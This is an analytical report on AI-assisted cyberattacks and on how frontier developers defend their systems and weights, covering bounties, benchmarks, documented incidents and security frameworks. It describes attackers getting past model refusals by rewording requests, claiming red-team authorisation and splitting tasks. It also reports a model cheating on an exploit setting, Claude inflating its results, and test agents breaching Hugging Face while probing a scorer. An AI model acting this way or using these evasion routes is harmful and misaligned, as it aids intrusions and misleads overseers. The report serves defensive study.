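He valued his own time at $4,000, bringing the total cost to $6,283, and argued that this was already profitable on the legitimate market. He cited Google's v8CTF competition, which pays $10,000 for an exploit of V8, and a $5,000 award that Discord had paid his company for an earlier find. But v8CTF pays only the first person to exploit the latest version, so an exploit for Chrome 138 wouldn't qualify, and another $5,000 from Discord wouldn't cover his costs. He also said strangers on Twitter had offered ten times Discord's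 award. If those offers were genuine, the work was profitable on the illegitimate market rather than the legitimate one.

To estimate what AI developers' rewards can pay for, each row below divides the same $6,283 total by a reward. The result is the probability of payment at which the work breaks even.

| Reward | Amount | Chance of payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Discord's earlier award to Hacktron | $5,000 | More than 100% |
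| Anthropic's highest reward at launch | $10,000 | 63% |
| OpenAI, critical flaw in a core product | up to $30,000 | at least 21% |
| OpenAI, exceptional critical flaw | up to $100,000 | at least 6% |

Even a researcher with a finished exploit may find that someone else has already reported the bug, and one who is just starting may never get an exploit working. With Anthropic's launch rewards, a project like this would make sense only for someone fairly sure of the top payment, while with OpenAI's it could be a reasonable gamble. This is only a rough guide, because attacking a hosted service is different work from attacking a browser whose code anyone can read.

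### Open-weight models a few months behind

The effect of banning an attacker from a developer's models depends on what the attacker can use instead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones and put the open-weight models' lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

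| Open-weight model | Level on short tasks | Level on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

A lag of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model, which did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't the best of its time. Both lagged further on the long network attack than on the short tasks. AISI treats that difference as weaker evidence because it has only a few cyber ranges, but it is another sign that skill at single steps doesn't guarantee skill at a whole operation.

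CAISI, the testing group within the US standards agency NIST, broadly agrees. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, though behind the best American models.

Open-weight models are also cheap. At the companies' advertised prices, an attempt at a range that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Refusals were also a small obstacle. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, and AISI asked again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was set. Better refusals wouldn't solve the problem because, as NIST (2026) points out, people who run a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

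After a ban, an attacker can therefore still use AI that is roughly as capable as the best closed models were some months earlier. How much capability he loses depends on how much the best closed models improved in those months. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, yet Mythos Preview wrote more than ten times as many exploits in ExploitGym. An attacker who lost access to Mythos Preview in July and switched to GLM-5.2 would have lost a lot of capability, because GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks and worse on its cyber range.

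The advantage may not last. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, and adding AISI's four to seven months puts an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026. AISI warns against reading its figures this way, because nobody knew whether open models would repeat so large a jump. Still, a developer would be unwise to count on much more time than that. It should fix any flaw in its own systems that only the best closed models can find or exploit before open models catch up, because after that no ban will keep attackers from the capability.

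### How well the tests represent real attacks

The networks in AISI's ranges had no security staff or detection tools, and models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. This matters most for repeated attempts. A model that succeeds three times in ten has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, but on a monitored network the first failure might alert the defenders and end the attack. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

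Real defenders miss things too, and Hacktron knows of only one company that noticed its image attacks. AISI has also had several models attack a staging copy of one of its own systems, with the same detection tools and defences as the live version, and every model found something worth fixing. This shows that models can find weaknesses in a real, maintained system, though finding a weakness falls far short of taking over a network undetected.

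A second doubt is that the models' training data may have included information about the flaws. This can't explain most of BountyBench's Detect results, because flaws worth $7,920 of the $9,700 became public after the training data ended. In ExploitGym, some of the kernel flaws have published exploits, but most of the tasks have no public solution, and the judge was supposed to reject copies of known exploits. Irregular's test avoids most of the problem by using current products. Exploits recalled from training data are also useful to a real attacker, because they can work against companies that haven't installed the fixes.

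The models in ExploitGym also ran without the filters that ordinary customers face. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues turned OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the agent ran any commands, and none of the remaining attempts came close to an exploit. So the main results apply to vetted users, thieves with a copy of the weights and, a few months later, users of open-weight models. They overstate what an ordinary customer could do by asking directly.

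But the researchers didn't disguise their requests in that trial, and an attacker would. BountyBench tested the effect of wording by accident. In that study, o3-high refused 14.1% of the time in Codex but only 0.37% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' own agent, which told the model it was helping a security expert with a bug bounty. They think the wording was the likely cause. Hacktron pretended to be in a hacking competition, which worked on Opus 5 in much the same way.

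In some respects the tests understate the danger. ExploitGym allowed one attempt per task, with no specialised tools for analysing programs. Different models also solved different tasks, and an attacker could use several. All the models together produced 239 exploits, including those from the six-hour runs, compared with 157 for the best single model.

Human help is the hardest thing to account for, because the tests leave it out and Hacktron's accounts mix it in with the models' work. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of its value. Working alone in ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 exploited two of the 185 V8 flaws with the protections off and neither of those with them on. In Hacktron's account, a researcher guided mostly the same model for 20 hours, and it produced a working attack that included a bypass of V8's internal sandbox. The researcher says he didn't teach it any exploitation techniques,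 but he noticed when it was going in circles, stopped it from guessing, and pointed it at a flaw he knew was workable. At one point the model changed a setting to make the attack trivial, and somebody had to recognise that as cheating.

Mythos Preview, working alone, exploited 17 V8 flaws with the protections on. The attacks targeted only V8, not a whole browser, but they suggest that a better model can replace some of that supervision within a single generation. Finding out what an expert could do with Mythos Preview would take a trial in which people of different skill levels attempt the same attacks with and without the model. The results for experts may matter most to an AI developer, since the people most likely to try to steal its model weights already know how to break into a network.

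## Observed attacks that used AI

Real intrusions include much that the controlled tests leave out, such as working defences, safeguards that may refuse a request, and people who steer the model. But the public learns only about attacks that somebody noticed and chose to describe. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online catalogue, lists 289 published cases from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or plausibly did. Its compilers grade a case "confirmed" if the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. They grade a case "strong" if AI use is inferred from the attacker's code, and "suspected" if the evidence is thin or is the attacker's own claim.

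About half the cases (146) are confirmed, but only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers, so most cases rely on a single publisher's account. AI ran the attack on its own in 25 cases and assisted a person in 197. The share of cases in which AI carried out attack work itself rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026. This fits the rise in test scores, though more investigators may also be looking for such cases now.

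### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that a group was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign and banning accounts, and it confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

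A human operator entered a target, and the group's software split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tried out stolen credentials. A person had to approve the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of the stolen credentials to go further into the network, and the final choice of data to take. The group mostly used ordinary open-source tools, and its own code mainly connected them to Claude.

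Anthropic says that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work independently, based on the pace and volume of requests, which at their peak ran to thousands, at several operations per second. A person couldn't type that fast, so the speed is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show what share of the work AI did. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it counted tasks, requests or hours. In one of its examples, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on a stage that took Claude one to four hours. In another, the person spent 5 to 20 minutes and Claude two to six hours. The human share of the time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%, while Anthropic puts human effort overall at 10–20%. Time is also a poor measure of importance, since choosing the target may take only a minute but determine whether the attack is worth anything.

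The main criticism of the report is that outsiders can't check its claims, including the attribution to China and the number of break-ins. Security teams normally publish technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, so that other organisations can search their own records for the same intruder. Anthropic published no such indicators and no full prompts. It may have had good reasons, including the victims' privacy, and it says it informed the authorities and affected organisations.

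Anthropic also had something to gain, because an account of how much Claude can do is partly an advertisement, and the report ends by recommending AI for defence. But one unflattering finding was that Claude often exaggerated its results, claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, much as bounty programmes have to check invented reports. The campaign is reasonable evidence that AI could do much of the labour in a state operation months before Mythos Preview existed, but the 80–90% figure deserves little weight.

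### A zero-day that Google attributes to AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a zero-day exploit that Google believes is the first developed by attackers with AI. Criminals had a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a browser, though they still needed a valid username and password. Google warned the tool's maker and says the warning may have prevented a planned mass attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors probably interfered with their use of the exploit. Google doesn't report any victims.

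SiliconANGLE called it the first confirmed case, but Google inferred, with high confidence, that the criminals used AI. Google had no record of the prompts and doesn't think the criminals used its own Gemini model. It relied on the script's instructional comments, textbook layout and invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

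Google's other argument concerns the type of flaw. The tool's programmers had written an exception into the login check that contradicted the check's purpose. Conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes because they look for crashes and careless handling of data. A language model, however, can compare what code does with what its programmers seem to have intended. This makes discovery by AI plausible but doesn't prove it, because human researchers also find flaws of this type.

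### Logs captured from attackers

The best public record of how a criminal uses AI comes from files an attacker left on someone else's server. In *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the security research group OALABS explains that a friend discovered the intruder and copied his files before cleaning the machine. The files held more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions, including the attacker's prompts and the models' reasoning, and documented breaches of at least 14 companies. OALABS could therefore see what the attacker did and what the models did. In the attacks they reported, Google had to infer this, and Anthropic described it without releasing the underlying records.

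According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often typed vague instructions and left Claude to research exposed services, identify possible flaws and write the exploits. This case is much stronger evidence about unskilled attackers than Hacktron's authorised break-in at OpenAI, which took an experienced team. But the evidence is limited because nobody has said how well the 14 companies defended themselves or how many others the attacker failed to breach.

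The models refused few requests. OALABS counted nine policy blocks from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2-Codex, about one for every 100 sessions. The attacker described his work as an authorised red-team exercise and reworded any request that a model blocked. Claude also blocked several requests from OALABS's own staff while they were building a tool to analyse the logs.

Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. Intent is easier to recognise at that point, but the attacker already has the data. He eventually got suggestions that included extortion and selling access, though Help Net Security notes that nothing in the logs confirms he earned anything.

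On 2 February 2026 the attacker broke into a software developer's rented server, and two weeks later he copied the whole server, including its Claude installation, to his own machine. An identity check at registration would not have stopped him, because he hadn't signed up for Claude and the check would have vetted the developer.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected prompt histories that other attackers had also exposed by accident. People of all skill levels had used AI to write attack software and find flaws, mostly with closed models, and they easily got around the safeguards. The preference for closed models may partly reflect how the researchers found the logs. Talos describes records left on machines running applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and attackers running open-weight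 models in other software might leave different traces.

### Automated attacks on newly patched software

By November 2026 Google had found an operation that used software patches to develop and launch attacks without a person involved. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an exposed server running software called exploit_agent, which used several leading models and some that ran locally. When the maker of a popular web application announced a patch, exploit_agent compared the code before and after, worked out what the patch fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. The server also held data stolen from victims, though the published account doesn't give the number of automated attacks that succeeded.

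Attackers can automate their work in the 30 days after a patch, when Anthropic's bounty excludes widely publicised zero-days. The developer's staff also face more false alarms. After two patches for the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and security workers had to check each one.

Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. One high month doesn't establish a trend, and Google's count doesn't show how many involved AI. The FBI provided more direct evidence on 13 November, when it warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, since at least August. The targets included technology companies, governments and hospitals.

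The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. This 80% success rate may overstate how often such attacks succeed, because organisations have less reason to investigate a failed attack or to find out whether the attacker used AI. Anthropic could see GTG-1002's failures as well as its successes, and GTG-1002 breached only a handful of its roughly 30 targets.

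Applied to the main accounts, the catalogue's definitions give these grades:

| Case | Source | Evidence published | Grade for use of AI | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic, whose model the group used | Stages and timings, no technical indicators | Confirmed | Degree of automation |
| Zero-day in an administration tool | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Features of the script | Strong | Whether AI found the flaw |
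| Breaches of 14 companies | OALABS, which had the logs | Models, dates, prompts and policy blocks | Confirmed | Number of failed attempts |
| exploit_agent | Google, reported by Help Net Security | Contents of the attacker's server | Confirmed | Number of successful attacks |

### Which attackers get caught

Three of these discoveries depended on the attackers' carelessness. The attacker in the OALABS case left his logs on a stolen server, the operator of exploit_agent left a server exposed, and Talos collected its records from similar accidents. Google says that current attack tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent careless and noisy attackers, while the people most likely to steal model weights are careful and quiet.

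A developer's own records have a different gap, because they cover only the misuse it detects on its own models. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample leaves out attackers who used a competitor's model or an open-weight one, and Claude users whose requests looked legitimate enough to avoid a ban. Anthropic suggested that GTG-1002 reflected how attackers use other companies' models too. That may well be true, but Anthropic could not see how those models were used.

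*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports finding no malicious cyber activity on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which Anthropic says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if an attacker had hidden successfully.

One group in the report, GTG-20006, did work hard to avoid detection. Anthropic links the group, which targeted more than 20 organisations, to Russian state espionage. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. This account is better supported than the one about GTG-1002, because Anthropic named the malware and Microsoft had separately described the group's method of attacking hotel guests through the hotel wifi. The case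 suggests that AI can reduce the value of each new detection rule, since the attacker no longer needs a programmer to change the malware in response.

Anthropic concludes that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out sophisticated attacks. The OALABS logs support this for attacks on ordinary companies. CyberScoop also highlights a case in the September report in which Chinese undergraduates ran an operation that produced exploits. But no public case shows an unskilled person using AI to get into a leading AI developer's protected systems.

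### Criminals who use bug bounties

Some attackers take part in bounty programmes. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, who claimed to have collected legitimate HackerOne rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. This is only the attacker's claim, but he would have had an incentive to do it, since he could earn a reward for reporting one flaw while using another, or access he already had, for extortion. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a researcher who submits a good report has revealed everything.

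The same attacker also seems to have copied bug bounty submissions to learn about particular targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code built from more than 85,000 cases that WooYun, a Chinese bounty platform, collected between 2010 and 2016. These cases guide the model towards logic errors that it might otherwise overlook.

A model can use one published flaw as an example when it searches for others like it, which is a reason to check the rest of a product before publishing a report. Keeping all reports secret would go too far, because defenders also learn from them and researchers rely on publication for credit.

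### Suppliers, stolen keys and copied outputs

In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several open-source projects, including LiteLLM, a package that lets one program use models from many AI developers. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, TeamPCP got in through malicious packages and proposed code changes, then added a program that stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens from companies' software build systems. It made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, handled numerous cases, so the evidence for this account goes beyond TeamPCP's own claim.

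Google warned that the LiteLLM compromise could expose many companies' AI service keys, but it gave no count. The compromise is an example of the dependency hijacking that Anthropic's bounty excludes.

Attackers can also change the settings of an AI tool that programmers already trust. Help Net Security reports that a suspected North Korean group got into cryptocurrency companies' code repositories and changed Claude Code's settings files. When a programmer started Claude Code, it downloaded a backdoor. Programmers at AI developers use coding agents too, so anyone who can change a shared repository may be able to install a backdoor on their computers in the same way.

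Many break-ins start with a credential left exposed. Anthropic found that another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys. In several intrusions, attackers stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers, which let them use models in that company's name. They used one of these keys for about three weeks of attacks on other organisations.

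Criminals now sell stolen access to AI models. Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges have exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and totaled $1 million in the worst. Underground prices range from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, so the 2.3 billion tokens in Hacktron's Chrome project would cost between $230 and $57,500, compared with the $2,283 that Hacktron reported. The saving is uncertain because the cheapest models may be too weak, but buyers also avoid using an account that a developer can trace to them. Google has seen Chinese groups pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, which spreads suspicious requests across many apparent customers.

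A competitor may want a model's answers more than its help with an attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Anthropic can see the requests used for this kind of copying, called distillation, and try to link the accounts that sent them. It can't see another company's training, so it has better evidence that answers were collected than of how much they improved a rival model.

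Anthropic's September report mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. Anthropic offers Fable to ordinary customers, so the case doesn't establish that anyone gained unauthorised access to the more restricted Mythos models.

### The intrusion that came from OpenAI's tests

The best documented attack by a large group of agents came from a test by OpenAI rather than from criminals. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the test of exploit writing, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used both credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained production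 credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that 700 agents took part in the attack. They shared methods and credentials on a message board. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk but gave the others useful information. METR says the group reached milestones that agents couldn't have reached alone. The controlled tests treat each attempt as separate, but if agents share what they learn, one agent's success can become the starting point for hundreds of others.

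OpenAI warns that attackers may adopt such groups. Attackers would need a suitable model and a lot of computing capacity, though stolen accounts could supply some of that. The incident is weaker evidence about stealth or theft, because METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand the test's automated scorer. A criminal would give the agents a different goal and might tell them to avoid detection.

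The timing of OpenAI's response is also worrying. On 27 June a monitoring tool warned staff about scanning inside the research network. They traced it to the evaluation and decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, but cyber evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

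The June alarm worked, but staff expected hostile-looking behaviour from a hacking test, and a human intruder in the same network might benefit from that expectation. OpenAI's security lesson is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be strong and independent of each other, so that one mistake doesn't defeat them all. A public bounty can't test this well, because outside researchers don't normally have access to the internal environment where the attack began.

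### What attackers have reached

| Case | Asset reached |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM compromise, March 2026 | Cloud keys and GitHub tokens, possibly keys to AI services |
| Stolen AI keys, 2026 | Model access and computing capacity, at a customer's expense |
| Alleged copying of Claude | Model outputs that could help train a competitor |
| OpenAI's research environment, June and July 2026 | Administrator control of an internal software service |
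| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Production credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories |

None of these accounts describes the theft of a frontier developer's weights. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that frontier models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise" and that attackers were targeting the software around them instead. Google develops such models itself, but its observation fits the cases in the table.

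The absence of known thefts is still weak evidence that nobody has stolen any weights, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The intelligence agencies in RAND's highest categories would also have good reason to keep a theft secret, and they are less likely than OALABS's attacker to leave their logs on somebody else's server.

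## How developers are changing their defences

Writing a working exploit used to take a rare skill, so a company could leave many minor flaws unfixed and rarely be harmed. Attackers can now pay to use a model that has that skill. In the ExploitGym tests, standard protections made GPT-5.5's exploits rarer and more expensive but didn't stop them all. Developers therefore have to assume that someone will exploit any flaw an outsider can reach. They can turn on every standard protection to make exploits more expensive, and they can isolate the programs most likely to fail. If OpenAI's help forum had decoded pictures in a sealed environment, away from the stored login tokens, Hacktron's researchers would have gained far less from the picture they uploaded.

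### Chains, suppliers and time

Small flaws matter more when a model can combine them. OpenAI writes that agents now remember what they learned in earlier sessions and use it to connect weaknesses across a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs four flaws in a row and the developer has had an even chance of fixing each one. Each chain has a 1 in 16 chance of still working, but an attacker who can try 20 separate chains has a 72% chance that at least one works. Fixing more flaws helps, and so does making each flaw less useful, mainly by limiting what a stolen login token can do, as OpenAI did after Hacktron's report.

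An attacker who can't get through a developer's own software can try its suppliers' software. In early October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported through Anthropic's bug bounty that it had reached the company's internal data. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days without success, and that its AI agents then got in through flaws in third-party business software in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic's staff discuss its frontier models in those messages, according to Inc. Russia, which relays the Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic says Cathedral saw no source code, model weights or customers' conversations.

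The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before the report arrived, and staff cut off the access the same day. That is a good sign, but the loss may still have been serious, because a thief might learn research secrets from Slack without accessing the model weights.

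Anthropic disconnected the affected services until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the vulnerabilities. Alex Stamos, now head of security at the AI start-up Cognition, called the finding serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Although a developer can't rewrite a supplier's code, it can limit what each connected account may read, for example by letting a sales tool read customers' names but not the company's message history.

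Developers also have less time to install a fix, because attackers' software such as exploit_agent can turn a new patch into an attack automatically. They therefore need to patch faster and then check that the fix has reached every machine. But rushed patching can itself cause failures. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email, American flights and JPMorgan Chase's banking services within days of each other. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that the US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, ruled out a cyberattack and blamed the failures on many institutions patching and upgrading old systems. Senator Mark Warner said that AI was finding flaws so quickly that companies felt enormous pressure to patch them all at once. Other experts wanted an investigation before they accepted any explanation, so the outages are weak evidence about AI, though they are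 a better argument for testing patches before release.

### Keeping the weights in

Model weights need a defence that still works after an intruder has got past all the others. Because the weights are so large, developers can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. At a limit of 10 megabits a second (an invented figure), copying one terabyte would take more than nine days, during which somebody might notice. A 100-kilobyte file of research notes would leave in less than a tenth of a second, so this defence works much better for weights than for research secrets.

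eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. The company has also cut back standing access (permission that is always on) to systems holding model weights and customer data.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. A misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator had given the models internet access, and Anthropic had switched off their cyber safeguards for the tests. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic has since moved its riskiest internal test environments to stronger isolation. It also has unreleased models try to escape from the software that confines them, and patches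 the weaknesses they find. The stronger isolation should also slow human intruders.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had also introduced restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those issues were serious and how many others remain open.

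### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report offers a way to judge such measures together. It sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which match the five attacker categories, OC1 to OC5. A system at SL1 should keep out amateurs, one at SL2 individual professional hackers, and one at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and SL5 the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

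RAND's researchers set the requirements for each level by asking experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of the 38 routes to the weights was for each category of attacker. If a route scored more than 1 for OC3, for example, SL3 had to include defences against it. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker categories and higher for states, so a developer can leave defences against those routes until it aims for SL4 or SL5. The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers but differed more about states, which makes the requirements for the upper levels less certain. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, describes the recommended benchmarks as preliminary in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

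RAND defined each security level by the attackers it stops, so a developer can drop a level when attackers become more capable, even if its defences stay the same. If a model lets one professional hacker do the work of a syndicate, a system built to stop lone hackers may no longer do so. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an IFP essay from the team behind RAND's levels, predicts that AI will strengthen poorly resourced attackers in this way.

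Nobody can fully test the top level, SL5, because the attackers it is meant to stop have skills years ahead of public knowledge. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, claims only that a system meeting them "could plausibly thwart" these attackers' operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have drawn up a parallel set of five levels for protecting research secrets, based on 44 routes to those secrets.

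### What developers promise, and who checks

Anthropic lists security first in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires it to publish. The security aim is to prevent theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the roadmap sets "public goals" and not commitments. A company can easily drop a goal, so outsiders should put more weight on measures already in place, such as the blocked traffic.

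Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company completed a plan for "world-class internal red-teaming" on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic itself judged this goal complete, and it concerned misuse of the company's models rather than their theft.

*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives an outside estimate of developers' security levels. The speaker's personal view was that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4 measures. If this is right, a leading intelligence agency could probably steal most developers' model weights using only its standard operations.

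OpenAI let two government institutes, CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK, examine its products and its safeguards against biological misuse. A summary of OpenAI's account, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), describes an attack that combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the model and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day. The British testers had access that the public lacks and met OpenAI's staff roughly every week. This is much closer to a proper inspection than a bounty is, but OpenAI took part voluntarily, and the tests did not cover the protection of model weights.

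In a later report on compliance, RAND studied how nuclear, chemical and health care companies come to follow security standards. It found that a compliance system needs capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, verification, and enforcement. The five levels could serve as the requirements for AI developers. Voluntary tests provide only part of the verification, because a developer can decline a test that it would fail.

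### Inside OpenAI's Defense Factory

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of its internal repairs. It declared a "code red" emergency and assigned more than 250 people to search over 100 service areas for flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports that a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers took part. OpenAI then began turning this effort into a permanent operation called the Defense Factory, in which AI agents do most of the routine work in five steps.

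The agents first build an inventory by comparing cloud records, software settings and lists of responsible teams, and they link each exposed service to its code and its owner. Without this step, a forgotten server might never be scanned. Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, while the inventory was still incomplete. OpenAI had begun by gathering existing findings into one list, so it probably knew about many of these issues already. The figure is better evidence of the effect of prioritising security than of AI's ability to discover flaws.

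OpenAI's agents read the source code and look for paths an attacker might take. Their findings go into a common pool with reports from other sources, and bounty reports would naturally go there too. OpenAI identified 37% of findings as duplicates, and at one stage it stopped sending findings to engineers until its agents got better at recognising duplicates.

The agents then try to confirm each finding by attacking an isolated copy of the affected service. They reproduced 19.5% of findings, and OpenAI reports a false-positive rate of 0.81% after this check. It doesn't publish the underlying counts or say whether it removed the duplicates before calculating the 19.5% figure.

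| Step, starting from 1,000 findings (illustration) | If duplicates came out first | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that went into the calculation | 630 | 1,000 |
| Reproduced at runtime (19.5%) | 123 | 195 |
| False positives among these (0.81%) | about 1 | about 2 |

Engineers can trust a confirmed finding, which is a great improvement on the reports curl was getting in 2025. But the low error rate applies only to confirmed findings. Some of the unconfirmed ones were harmless, and some may have been real flaws in services that the agents couldn't set up properly. OpenAI ran into missing components and mismatched settings, and had to learn to tell whether an attack had failed or the test hadn't run properly.

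OpenAI could estimate how many flaws its agents miss by planting known ones and counting how many the agents find. Its bounty provides another check, because any valid flaw that an outsider reports in code the Defense Factory has already scanned is one the agents missed. The bounty would therefore be useful even if internal scanning became very good, and OpenAI could publish the number of these missed flaws without revealing any of them.

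Once a flaw is confirmed, agents assign it to a team. At first, people had to find the right team by hand. With better records, OpenAI raised the share of accepted assignments to 90.6%, so roughly one in 11 still needed correcting.

In the last step, Codex writes a patch and tests whether it stops the attack without breaking the service. People review important changes before release. OpenAI reversed only 0.53% of fixes, but a patch can stay in place without fixing the vulnerability. Its follow-up checks also found that some patches engineers had merged into the code were not running on its machines. An attacker can exploit the old version until the new one is running. OpenAI has expanded its checks on deployed fixes, but it still calls the automatic retest "proposed" in its description of the workflow.

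OpenAI has brought in Cathedral, the firm that broke into Anthropic's business systems, for its next sprint. The Tribune reports that Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses, test existing protections and assess fixes. Cathedral has recent experience with suppliers' software. It also sells this kind of service, so its praise for OpenAI's example is not independent. OpenAI already had SpecterOps running simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, but a second firm may notice weaknesses that SpecterOps misses because it is used to those systems.

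### Project Glasswing

AI developers also depend on software they don't write. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. The News International's *Project Glasswing explained* names Microsoft, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and Nvidia among the partners, with more than 40 others. AI developers run many of the same operating systems and libraries, so they also benefit when these flaws are fixed.

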